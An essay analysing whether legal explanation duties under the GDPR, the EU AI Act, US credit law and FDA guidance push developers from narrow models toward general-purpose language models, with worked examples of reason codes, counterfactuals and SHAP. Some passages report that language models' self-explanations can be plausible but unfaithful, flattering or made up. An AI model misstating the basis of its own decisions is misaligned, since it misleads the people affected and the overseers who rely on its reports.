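# When explainability requirements push toward more capable and riskier AI systems

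## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Explainable AI is the branch of AI that tries to give people reasons for AI systems' outputs. Some of the demand for it comes from engineers looking for faults, and some comes from explanation requirements, which are legal or contractual duties to give reasons for an AI system's output. These requirements matter most where the output affects someone directly, as when a lender turns down an applicant or a hospital acts on a scan.

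Many systems of this sort are narrow models: a developer builds them for one task, such as scoring loans or classifying X-rays, and they can do nothing else. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can do many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar case. Ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and it will write a paragraph. A model that outputs only a number or a label has no way to do that. Hence a worry about explanation requirements, which is that a duty meant to make AI more accountable could lead developers to replace narrow models with broader and more hazardous ones. The worry rests on five claims:

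1. Rules demand reasons in ordinary language.
2. Narrow models cannot supply them.
3. Developers therefore turn to general-purpose models.
4. General-purpose models bring abilities and hazards that the task never needed.
5. The reasons these models state may not be the real ones, so the decision stays as opaque as before.

The claims about rules, narrow models and developers form a chain, and if any of them is false, the requirement doesn't push anyone toward a general-purpose model. The claims about hazards and untrue reasons concern the harms and benefits of switching, and both must be true to produce the bad outcome the argument describes. A hospital might sensibly accept new hazards if the general-purpose model gave true reasons, while switching to a harmless model that gave untrue reasons would mostly waste money.

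People who want AI to explain itself in words have already made much of the case for the middle steps of the argument, without concluding that explainability requirements push toward riskier systems. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) describe a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and justifies it with scores for age (+0.12), blood pressure (−0.08) and kidney function (+0.15). A clinician can see which inputs affected the output, but not why the change makes clinical sense. They write that generative AI is currently the most viable technical means of giving this second kind of explanation. They add that it can work alongside the scores, so the original model could be kept.

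In September 2023 the blogger Peter McCluskey, looking for an alternative to a pause on AI development, made the opposite argument in *Require AGI to be Explainable*. He proposed that explanation requirements would slow risky AI more than safe AI. Explaining a system that works in concepts foreign to people should cost its developer more, so the rule would discourage such systems. He gave the idea only a "lukewarm endorsement". The two arguments differ on what counts as an explanation. McCluskey explicitly ruled out asking the AI how it reached its answer; he wanted developers to test which changes in conditions change the answer. A model's ability to talk about its reasoning doesn't help it meet that standard, but it is most of what compliance takes under a rule that accepts the model's own account.

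### A loan scorecard and an X-ray classifier

Take a lender's scorecard with twelve inputs: income, existing debt, length of credit history, missed payments and so on. Each input earns points, and the score is the sum,

$$S = p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_{12}(x_{12}),$$

where $x_i$ is the applicant's value on input $i$ and $p_i(x_i)$ is the number of points the card awards for it. Suppose the lender approves anyone who reaches 600, and an applicant gets 570. Her two years of credit history earned 20 points, where ten years would have earned 65. That shortfall of 45 is the largest on her card. The lender can therefore send her a reason code, which is a standard phrase attached to a factor that lowered the score: "credit history too short". It can also tell her that ten years of history, with everything else unchanged, would have brought her to 615 and an approval. Both statements fall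 out of the arithmetic. For a model like this, the claim that narrow models cannot supply reasons is false.

A model might receive a chest X-ray and output one of two labels, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, explains that computer vision has traditionally worked this way, with models taking in images and producing labels, boxes or outlines of regions. The image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 50,176 of them, each giving the brightness of one pixel.

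The number of inputs is a problem, but a bigger one is that individual pixels have no fixed meaning. The scorecard's third input is length of credit history for every applicant, whereas pixel 31,407 shows part of a rib in one patient and lung in the next, and would show something else if the first patient moved slightly to the left. No reason code can therefore be assigned to it. McCluskey described the same problem using a photograph of a leather oak, which a classifier has to label as a tree or a bush. He wrote that changing one pixel at a time and watching the answer would produce an unreadably long list of explanations, none of them helpful. Height or branch structure would be a much better reason, but something would first have to identify those features from the pixels.

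Developers often explain a model's output with a heat map, an overlay that colours the regions of an image with the most influence on that output. The map shows a radiologist where to look but doesn't identify what the model detected there, which might be cloudy tissue, the edge of a rib or a technician's marker in the corner of the film.

Many real systems fall between the two examples. A lender might feed the same twelve inputs into a model far too complex for anyone to work through by hand. Finding the reasons for a decision would then take some computation, but they would still be named inputs that the lender could list in the letter.

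### Inside the models

The X-ray classifier is a neural network, a model made of connected nodes in layers. Each node takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds the results and passes on a value. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake. In an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). No programmer writes these features in. Like the pixels, they have no names, so opening up the classifier does not solve the naming problem.

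Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that an explanation has to be short enough to read, but anything less than a full listing of the model's parameters and internal values loses information. As models grow, an explanation of fixed length must leave out more.

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The probability of a three-token text, for example, is the product of three such steps:

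$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2).$$

A language model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. If the model decides a loan application, it produces both the word "decline" and the explanation after it this way. Nothing in this procedure requires the explanation to reflect the computation that produced "decline". Training might still make it do so, but that has to be tested.

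A vision-language model takes images and text together as input. Vo divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. A common kind of encoder cuts the picture into patches, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers, so the 224-pixel X-ray becomes 196 patches. The connecting mechanism lets the language model use those patches as it generates text. Given the X-ray and the question "Is there pneumonia, and why?", the model can produce a label and a rationale, a short text that gives the reasons for one output. Some vision-language models only score how well a caption fits a picture, but those that generate text are the obvious replacement for a classifier that cannot.

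### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the vision-language model writes "cloudy area in the lower left lung", but its label depended on a marker showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine, the kind staff wheel to the beds of very sick patients. A doctor would find the explanation convincing and misunderstand how the model reached its label, even if the patient does have pneumonia.

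Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". Reading the explanation carefully would not reveal the problem, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict test.

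Explanations also differ in where they come from. In a self-explanation, the model that made a decision describes in words why it made it. An outside method instead runs a separate calculation on the model. LIME, a widely used outside method, fits a simple model that imitates the original's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, then uses the simple model to identify the important inputs. Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, and Sarkar notes that some critics reject stand-ins like LIME's simple model for that reason. But a stand-in makes its own predictions, so anyone can count how often they match the original's, whereas a reader has to infer predictions from a written explanation before checking them.

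In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They give several reasons for doubting that the explanations are faithful. The model writes its explanation by the same process that made the prediction, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. Language models also tend to flatter their users and make things up. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not establish how often self-explanations are unfaithful.

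Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend a mixed arrangement, in which a language model translates the results of a more faithful method into readable prose. A narrator model is a language model that does this for another model's computed reasons and takes no part in the decision. It can distort those reasons by leaving out a factor or inventing a cause, but the narrow model still makes the decision.

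The narrator is a problem for the five-claim argument. If a rule requires only plausible reasons, a narrator can supply them and the developer can keep the classifier. If the rule requires faithful reasons, self-explanations may also fail it, and the general-purpose model offers no clear way to comply. The push toward general-purpose models is strongest in the fairly specific case where enforcers expect fluent reasons from the model that makes the decision and do not check them.

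It also matters whether the duty is to explain one decision or a whole system. Sarkar separates explanations of individual predictions from explanations of a model's structure (how it works, what it can and cannot do) and of its construction (who built it, for what purpose, from what data). The developer of the X-ray classifier can describe its construction once, by hand, without a language model. Only a duty to explain each patient's result creates a steady demand for new text.

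### Three meanings of "more capable"

"More capable" can mean that a model has more parameters, handles a wider range of tasks, or does a given task better. These need not increase together, though people often speak as if they do.

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained an image classifier with two billion parameters. The smallest model in *SmolVLM* (2025), a family of vision-language models, has 256 million, about an eighth as many, yet it can write answers to questions about pictures. A developer who replaces a large classifier with a small vision-language model therefore gets a wider range of tasks with fewer parameters. Skill and range can also vary independently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a widely cited scheme that grades them on separate scales. Under the same scheme, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions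 of Lives* (2024) lists AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Size has also become a less reliable guide to skill. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from more computation during use, rather than from larger models alone.

Regulators have also had to choose among these meanings. Under the EU's AI rules, the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets an indicative threshold for general-purpose models of more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in training, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold may not qualify if it lacks significant generality, and one below it may still qualify.

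The distinction matters for the five-claim argument because its steps depend on different properties. A model needs range to produce a rationale, because it must write as well as classify. Many of the hazards require skill at particular tasks, such as finding flaws in software. A model might have enough range to discuss an X-ray but too little skill to help anyone break into a computer.

### What would break each claim

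The claim that rules require explanations in ordinary language fails if the legal texts accept something less than free prose, such as a ranked list of factors, a set of reason codes, or documentation of the system as a whole. A weaker version of the claim would hold if the texts accepted these but buyers or courts rejected them in practice.

The claim that narrow models cannot supply reasons would be refuted by a narrow image model that does. One candidate is an image model explained by an outside method with a narrator. Another is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts people can name, such as "fluid around the lung", and then decides from those concepts alone. A classifier with good explanations that misses more pneumonia is a poor counterexample. The source of the concept names also matters. If they come from a general-purpose model, the developer has not entirely avoided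 such models, though using one during development differs from having one read every patient's scan.

Whether developers switch to general-purpose models, and do so because of explainability requirements, depends on their motives and on money. Sarkar observes that explanations require labour and computing power, and expects customers to prefer a cheaper or better-performing model to a more explainable one. If he is right, developers may do the minimum the rule requires, or may adopt general-purpose models for reasons unrelated to explanation. Supporting the claim requires cases in which a developer gave up a working narrow model in order to comply. The claim fails if developers routinely comply with narrow models, or if they were switching at the same rate where no requirement applied.

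The claim about hazards starts from the known risks of general-purpose models, such as writing malicious code and helping with biological weapons. It would fail if the models developers use to meet explainability requirements were too weak to pose those risks, or if restricting a model to a single task reliably removed them. A general-purpose model also has to be compared with the narrow model it replaced, which had its own faults.

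*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle that makes the claim about unfaithful reasons testable. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the paper's example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and gives them different answers. Age evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. If models' explanations of their own answers generally help observers make such predictions, the claim that opacity remains is too strong. The claim would still have some force, because a patient receives one explanation, and a good average does little to show whether hers is misleading.

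## What explanation laws ask for

The five-claim argument starts from the claim that rules demand reasons in ordinary language, which can be checked against the legal texts. The relevant questions for each rule are who must explain, to whom, what the explanation must contain, and whether the model that made the decision has to write it. The last question matters most because if a lender's staff or a separate program may write the explanation, the lender has no legal reason to give up its scorecard.

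### A refused phone contract

In Europe's leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to a legal blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good, so she had reason to wonder how the agency had reached its result.

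She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule. A second court, responsible for enforcing the ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to hand over.

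The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the controller has to explain the method it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of her data the system used and how. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible account that misdescribes how the agency scored this customer would fall short, whether an employee or a language model wrote it.

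Disclosing the algorithm would also be insufficient, because the Court did not consider that concise or intelligible enough. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports the same conclusion about complex mathematical formulas. The right is meant to let people understand a decision and challenge it. If a lender printed the full formula for its twelve-input scorecard in a refusal letter, most applicants still couldn't work out from it why they were refused. The Court accepted that a usable explanation leaves things out, as long as what remains is true.

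It also suggested that the controller might explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and lenders can give one without using a model that can write. The scorecard lender can work it out from its own arithmetic, as it could for the applicant whose credit history was too short. A lender with a more complicated model can change an input and run the model again.

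Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the information just by claiming it was a trade secret. A controller that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. EU law does not allow a national rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure could also help with unfaithful explanations, since an authority that holds both the algorithm and the explanation can compare them, which the customer could not have done.

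The right is aimed at decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It generally does not apply when a radiologist sees a classifier's label and then makes up her own mind.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has one article on explanations between companies and another on explanations to individuals. Both concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices.

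Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the providers that develop high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the deployers that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (amended text, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*). Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe any technical capability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose classifier has no such capability can apparently omit that item, but the general duty of transparency still applies. The aai-institute engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of the article.

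An earlier draft went further. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. They would have required providers to use "all technical means available", judged by the state of the art, to make the output interpretable to themselves and to users. The final article doesn't include that phrase. If it did, a regulator could ask the developer of a classifier that outputs only labels why it hadn't used a vision-language model.

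Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the deployer's decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A bank employee could meet this requirement by writing that the bank's scoring system had rated the applicant as high risk, mainly because of her short credit history, and that a loan officer had reviewed the file and agreed.

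The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, hiring and biometric identification. AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead, so a patient whose X-ray goes through a classifier usually has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

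Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An applicant rejected by a fully automated system would use the GDPR instead. Article 86 mainly extends the right to cases where a person makes the final decision based on a system's output.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the CJEU's account of "meaningful" information should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and wants the explanations to help people spot breaches of the Act, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. These are an advocacy group's proposals, and regulators may not adopt them. Even if they did, much of the extra content would have to come from the deployer's records, because a model can't tell from an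 applicant's file whether anyone validated the model's training data or whether a loan officer really reviewed the case.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and sets a new date of 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 13 is in Section 2, so it will apply to credit scoring from December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

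It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It belongs to Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that a system's listing in Annex III is enough for Article 86 to apply.

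A transitional rule makes that dispute less important. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model today therefore has a good argument that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation before December 2027, or after that if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

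After December 2027, the transitional rule will also give private lenders a reason to keep a narrow model that works. A bank that keeps its old scorecard will stay exempt, but one that replaces it with a newly marketed general-purpose system will take on the full set of duties. The rule does not discourage switching before that date.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a softer duty. Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, which includes loan screening and medical devices, to plan how they will explain a system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data. They must do this only as far as is technically feasible. A developer could argue that little explanation is feasible for its image classifier. A strict regulator might answer that more would be feasible with a different model, but the more natural reading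 is that feasibility depends on the system the business already has.

### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that turns down an applicant to state its reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that these must be the specific, principal reasons and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", this wording requires explanations to be faithful.

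The law requires little explanation beyond that. A creditor must name the factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but need not explain the connection. Short reason codes, which lenders can compute from a model's inputs, are therefore enough if they are accurate. Meske and colleagues wanted generative AI to explain why a recommendation makes sense, which American credit law does not require.

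A related statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Anyone who uses a credit score in an adverse decision must list the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of importance. A creditor that has sent this list must still give its own specific reasons under ECOA.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so complex that the creditor itself could not identify its reasons for refusing an applicant. The bureau held that this complexity does not excuse the creditor from its duties. On that view, a creditor that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant cannot lawfully rely on the model for refusals.

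The 2023 circular concerned the bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Creditors may not tick the nearest box if it isn't the real reason. If an algorithm turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the creditor believed her profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The bureau had in mind a 2008 dispute in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

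A language model explaining its own decision could easily give one of these reasons, such as "Insufficient projected income," because it is sensible and familiar, even if the decision was based on something else. Regulation B treats that as a violation. A creditor that let a general-purpose model decide would need an independent way to establish which factors affected the decision.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (listed on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page) and the 2023 one (listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

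Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' duties, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no obligations of their own. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA, Regulation B and its official commentary, which are unchanged. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, tells lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders no longer have a clear signal that the main federal regulator will check their reasons against their models. If nobody does, a lender can get by with reasons that are merely plausible, and the legal obstacle to self-explanations matters less in practice.

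### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The American rule that most directly rewards software for presenting its reasons is an exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that a developer needs clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads the four conditions:

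1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

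The condition about independent review gives developers a commercial reason to show the basis of their software's advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating what the software is for, who should use it and what inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits her patients.

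The developer can write all of this once, and the guidance allows it to appear in either the software or the labelling. The method can be machine learning, and the algorithm can be complex or secret. A narrow model can therefore qualify without generating any text.

Some information does have to change from patient to patient. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the case, for instance which criteria in a guideline the patient met. In one of its examples, a program uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up options for people with chronic lung disease. It shows the patient's averages beside those of similar people and flags days with no step data. Ordinary software can produce this display from a template.

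One hypothetical program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. But it fails the review condition because the doctor can't tell which information from the records it considered, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The last of these gaps comes closest to a demand that the software explain an individual output, and a short list of factors would seem to fix it. A program that ranks treatments for depression also fails, partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

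Software that advises patients or their carers remains a medical device even if it explains its recommendations well. So does software for urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and expects it to grow under time pressure.

The X-ray classifier fails the condition about images. Software that analyses an X-ray is a device whether it outputs a label or a page of reasoning, so replacing the classifier with a vision-language model would not qualify a developer for this exemption. The FDA gives the example of a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but the program would remain under FDA oversight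 if it also analysed the image.

That leaves software that works from text, where language models are strong and the exemption is available. The January 2026 revisions gave developers more reason to build such software. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the condition about recommendations, but the FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer might well choose a general-purpose model to read records and write the advice.

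Other parts of the guidance make that choice harder. The developer should describe the data behind the software well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients, which is difficult when another company trained the model on a vast and mostly undisclosed collection of text. FDA staff said in a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the radiology summary program would fail if it drew on information that nobody could verify as coming from accepted sources. A language model might pass if it only matches records to a named guideline, but it would have more trouble if it relies on what it learned in training.

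The guidance is not binding, and developers may find other ways to enable independent review. The four conditions themselves are in the statute.

### A proposal to restrict explanations added afterwards

None of these rules specifies what kind of model an explanation must be based on. Witzel and colleagues think this is a mistake. They divide explainable AI into models that are interpretable by design, such as a short scorecard, and explanations added afterwards to models that people can't interpret. They want policymakers to distinguish between the two and to define "no-go" zones, by type of use and level of impact, where added explanations are unacceptable. For high-stakes decisions, they want rules that call for interpretable models.

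They argue that an added explanation only approximates the model, and that small changes in the data can produce a very different explanation. They also describe a problem with SHAP, an outside method that assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. When many inputs carry nearly the same information, SHAP splits the credit among them. If a lender records income in six slightly different ways, each version might receive a small share, and income could drop off a list of four key factors even though it mattered most.

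Their example of an interpretable model is a lending rule that approves anyone for whom

$$\frac{\text{yearly salary}}{1000} - \text{age} > 20.$$

Someone aged 35 who earns \$60,000 passes, because 60 − 35 = 25, but someone aged 50 who earns \$40,000 does not. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it counts age against applicants, which ECOA restricts. The authors concede that a rule of this kind with 50 or 100 terms would be impossible to grasp.

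They get around this limit with a method that selects a few important inputs, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. They conclude that it is now always possible to build an interpretable model. All three authors work for PolyML, the company behind the method, so this conclusion needs independent support. Knowing which seven inputs a neural network receives also doesn't reveal how it combines them.

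The line between the two categories is less clear than in the proposal. Witzel and colleagues class counterfactual explanations as added explanations and rate them as unsound, but the CJEU recommended them. If a lender reruns its real model with a longer credit history and the answer changes, it has learned a fact about that model. The fact is incomplete because it covers only one change, but it is exact.

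The paper deliberately leaves out generative AI, but by its reasoning a large language model's self-explanation would count as an added explanation, because it comes from a model whose workings nobody can read. A rule like this would keep both general-purpose models and the X-ray classifier out of the "no-go" zones, and a hospital would then need an interpretable model accurate enough to replace the classifier.

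### Which wordings favour general-purpose models

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Required content | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person concerned | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions for use, with explanatory capabilities "where applicable" | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
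| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force, with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Specific and accurate principal reasons | In force, without the CFPB's circulars |
| FDA exemption | Developer to health care professional | Inputs, method, data, validation and relevant patient facts | Available, but not for image analysis |

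None of these rules requires the deciding model to write the explanation. A person, a template or a narrator model can produce it, as long as recipients can understand it. The claim that rules demand reasons in ordinary language is therefore true only in a weak sense.

Phrases such as "clear and meaningful" and "plain language" favour fluent text, which gives developers a reason to use a language model somewhere, especially if regulators follow BEUC and expect an explanation with every significant decision. But the language model can write the explanation while the narrow model still makes the decision. The European Parliament's "all technical means available" was the wording most likely to have forced a change of model, but it didn't become law. "Where applicable" and "technically feasible" have the opposite effect, because they adjust the duty to the system the developer already has.

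Demands for accurate explanations discourage the use of general-purpose models. A lender that must report the factors "actually considered" needs to know what they were. It can test its own scorecard freely, but if it rents a general-purpose model from another company, it may have no access to the model's parameters, and the explanation the model generates doesn't establish which factors it used. This effect depends on enforcement, which has become less certain in the United States since 2025.

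The strongest rights to an explanation also tend to apply where narrow models' decisions are easiest to explain. Credit applicants have these rights in both the United States and Europe, and credit models mostly use inputs that already have names. Patients whose scans are read by an image classifier have much weaker rights, though the five-claim argument looks most convincing in their case.

Biometric systems are an exception because they often start from camera images, which do not give the deployer a list of named inputs to draw on. Annex III covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by their physical traits. Once the postponed rules apply, people affected by decisions based on these systems will be able to ask for an explanation. The deployer could still describe the system's role and the main elements of its own decision, which is all Article 86 expressly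 requires. If courts read the CJEU's stricter standard into the article, as BEUC hopes, deployers would need to find out what information the model had used from the image.

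## Putting a narrow model's reasons into words

Credit applicants have some of the strongest rights to an explanation, so a loan decision is a good first test of the claim that narrow models cannot give reasons. A lender might approve anyone who scores at least 620 on its scorecard and reject an applicant who scores 605. To explain the rejection, the lender compares her points on each input with the maximum for that input. She lost 40 points for high card utilisation (borrowing most of her credit card limit), 25 for a short credit history and 10 for several recent credit applications. She earned full points on everything else, so these losses account for the whole gap between her 605 and the maximum score of 680.

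The lender's software sorts the losses by size, looks up the reason code for each and puts the phrases into a template: "The main reasons for our decision were card balances too high compared with limits, credit history too short, and too many recent applications." This doesn't require a language model. The phrases name the factors on which she lost the most points, as American credit law requires.

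The software can also compute a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, define the search as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x^*} \; d(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x),$$

where $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ gives the decision and $d$ measures how far apart two sets of data are. Our applicant needs 15 more points. Without the recent applications she would recover 10 and reach 615, which is too few. A longer history could recover up to 25, but only after years of waiting. Suppose she uses 85% of her card limits, and the scorecard would deduct 20 points instead of 40 if she used 50%. Paying down her balances to that level would bring her to 625 and an approval, so the lender can tell her that.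 It has to choose $d$ sensibly, since the formula doesn't settle how many years of history equal a given cut in borrowing, and it should exclude changes she cannot make, such as being older.

The ranking of reasons also depends on the comparison used. Suppose a typical approved applicant loses 30 points on utilisation, 5 on history and none on recent applications. Our applicant loses 10 more points than that person on utilisation, 20 more on history and 10 more on recent applications, so short history becomes her main reason. Both lists are arithmetically correct, so a lender should choose one comparison in advance and be ready to defend it.

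### Additive models

Scorecards are one kind of additive model, in which the score is a sum of one term per input. In a basic logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, each term is a straight line and a final step turns the sum into a probability. In a generalised additive model, or GAM, the terms can be curves learned from data, so risk might fall steeply over the first five years of credit history and then level off.

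The reasons are exact because the terms don't interact. High utilisation lowers our applicant's score by 40 points whatever her history looks like, and changing one input moves the score only by the difference on that input's curve. The reasons describe exactly how the model reached the score, but they don't show that a short history makes someone a worse borrower.

Some additive models, called GA²Ms, also include terms for pairs of inputs. Developers usually regard these as transparent because each two-input term can be plotted as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the learned maps are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a simple smooth bump. On six datasets, it was roughly as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to GA²Ms. A jagged curve matters less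 when writing a refusal letter, which requires only the curve's height at the applicant's value. It matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether the whole curve makes sense.

### Shapley values for more complex models

Many banks use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In these models the effect of one input depends on the others, so no input has a fixed number of points. The usual remedy is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

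One version starts from a reference applicant and switches her inputs, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. Each input gets the change in score that follows its switch, averaged over every possible order of switching:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ f(\text{after switching } j) - f(\text{before switching } j) \big].$$

Suppose high utilisation alone lowers the score by 10 points, recent applications alone don't change it, and the two together lower it by 50. If utilisation is switched first, 10 points are attributed to it and 40 to recent applications. In the other order, recent applications get 0 and utilisation gets 50. The averages are 30 for utilisation and 20 for recent applications.

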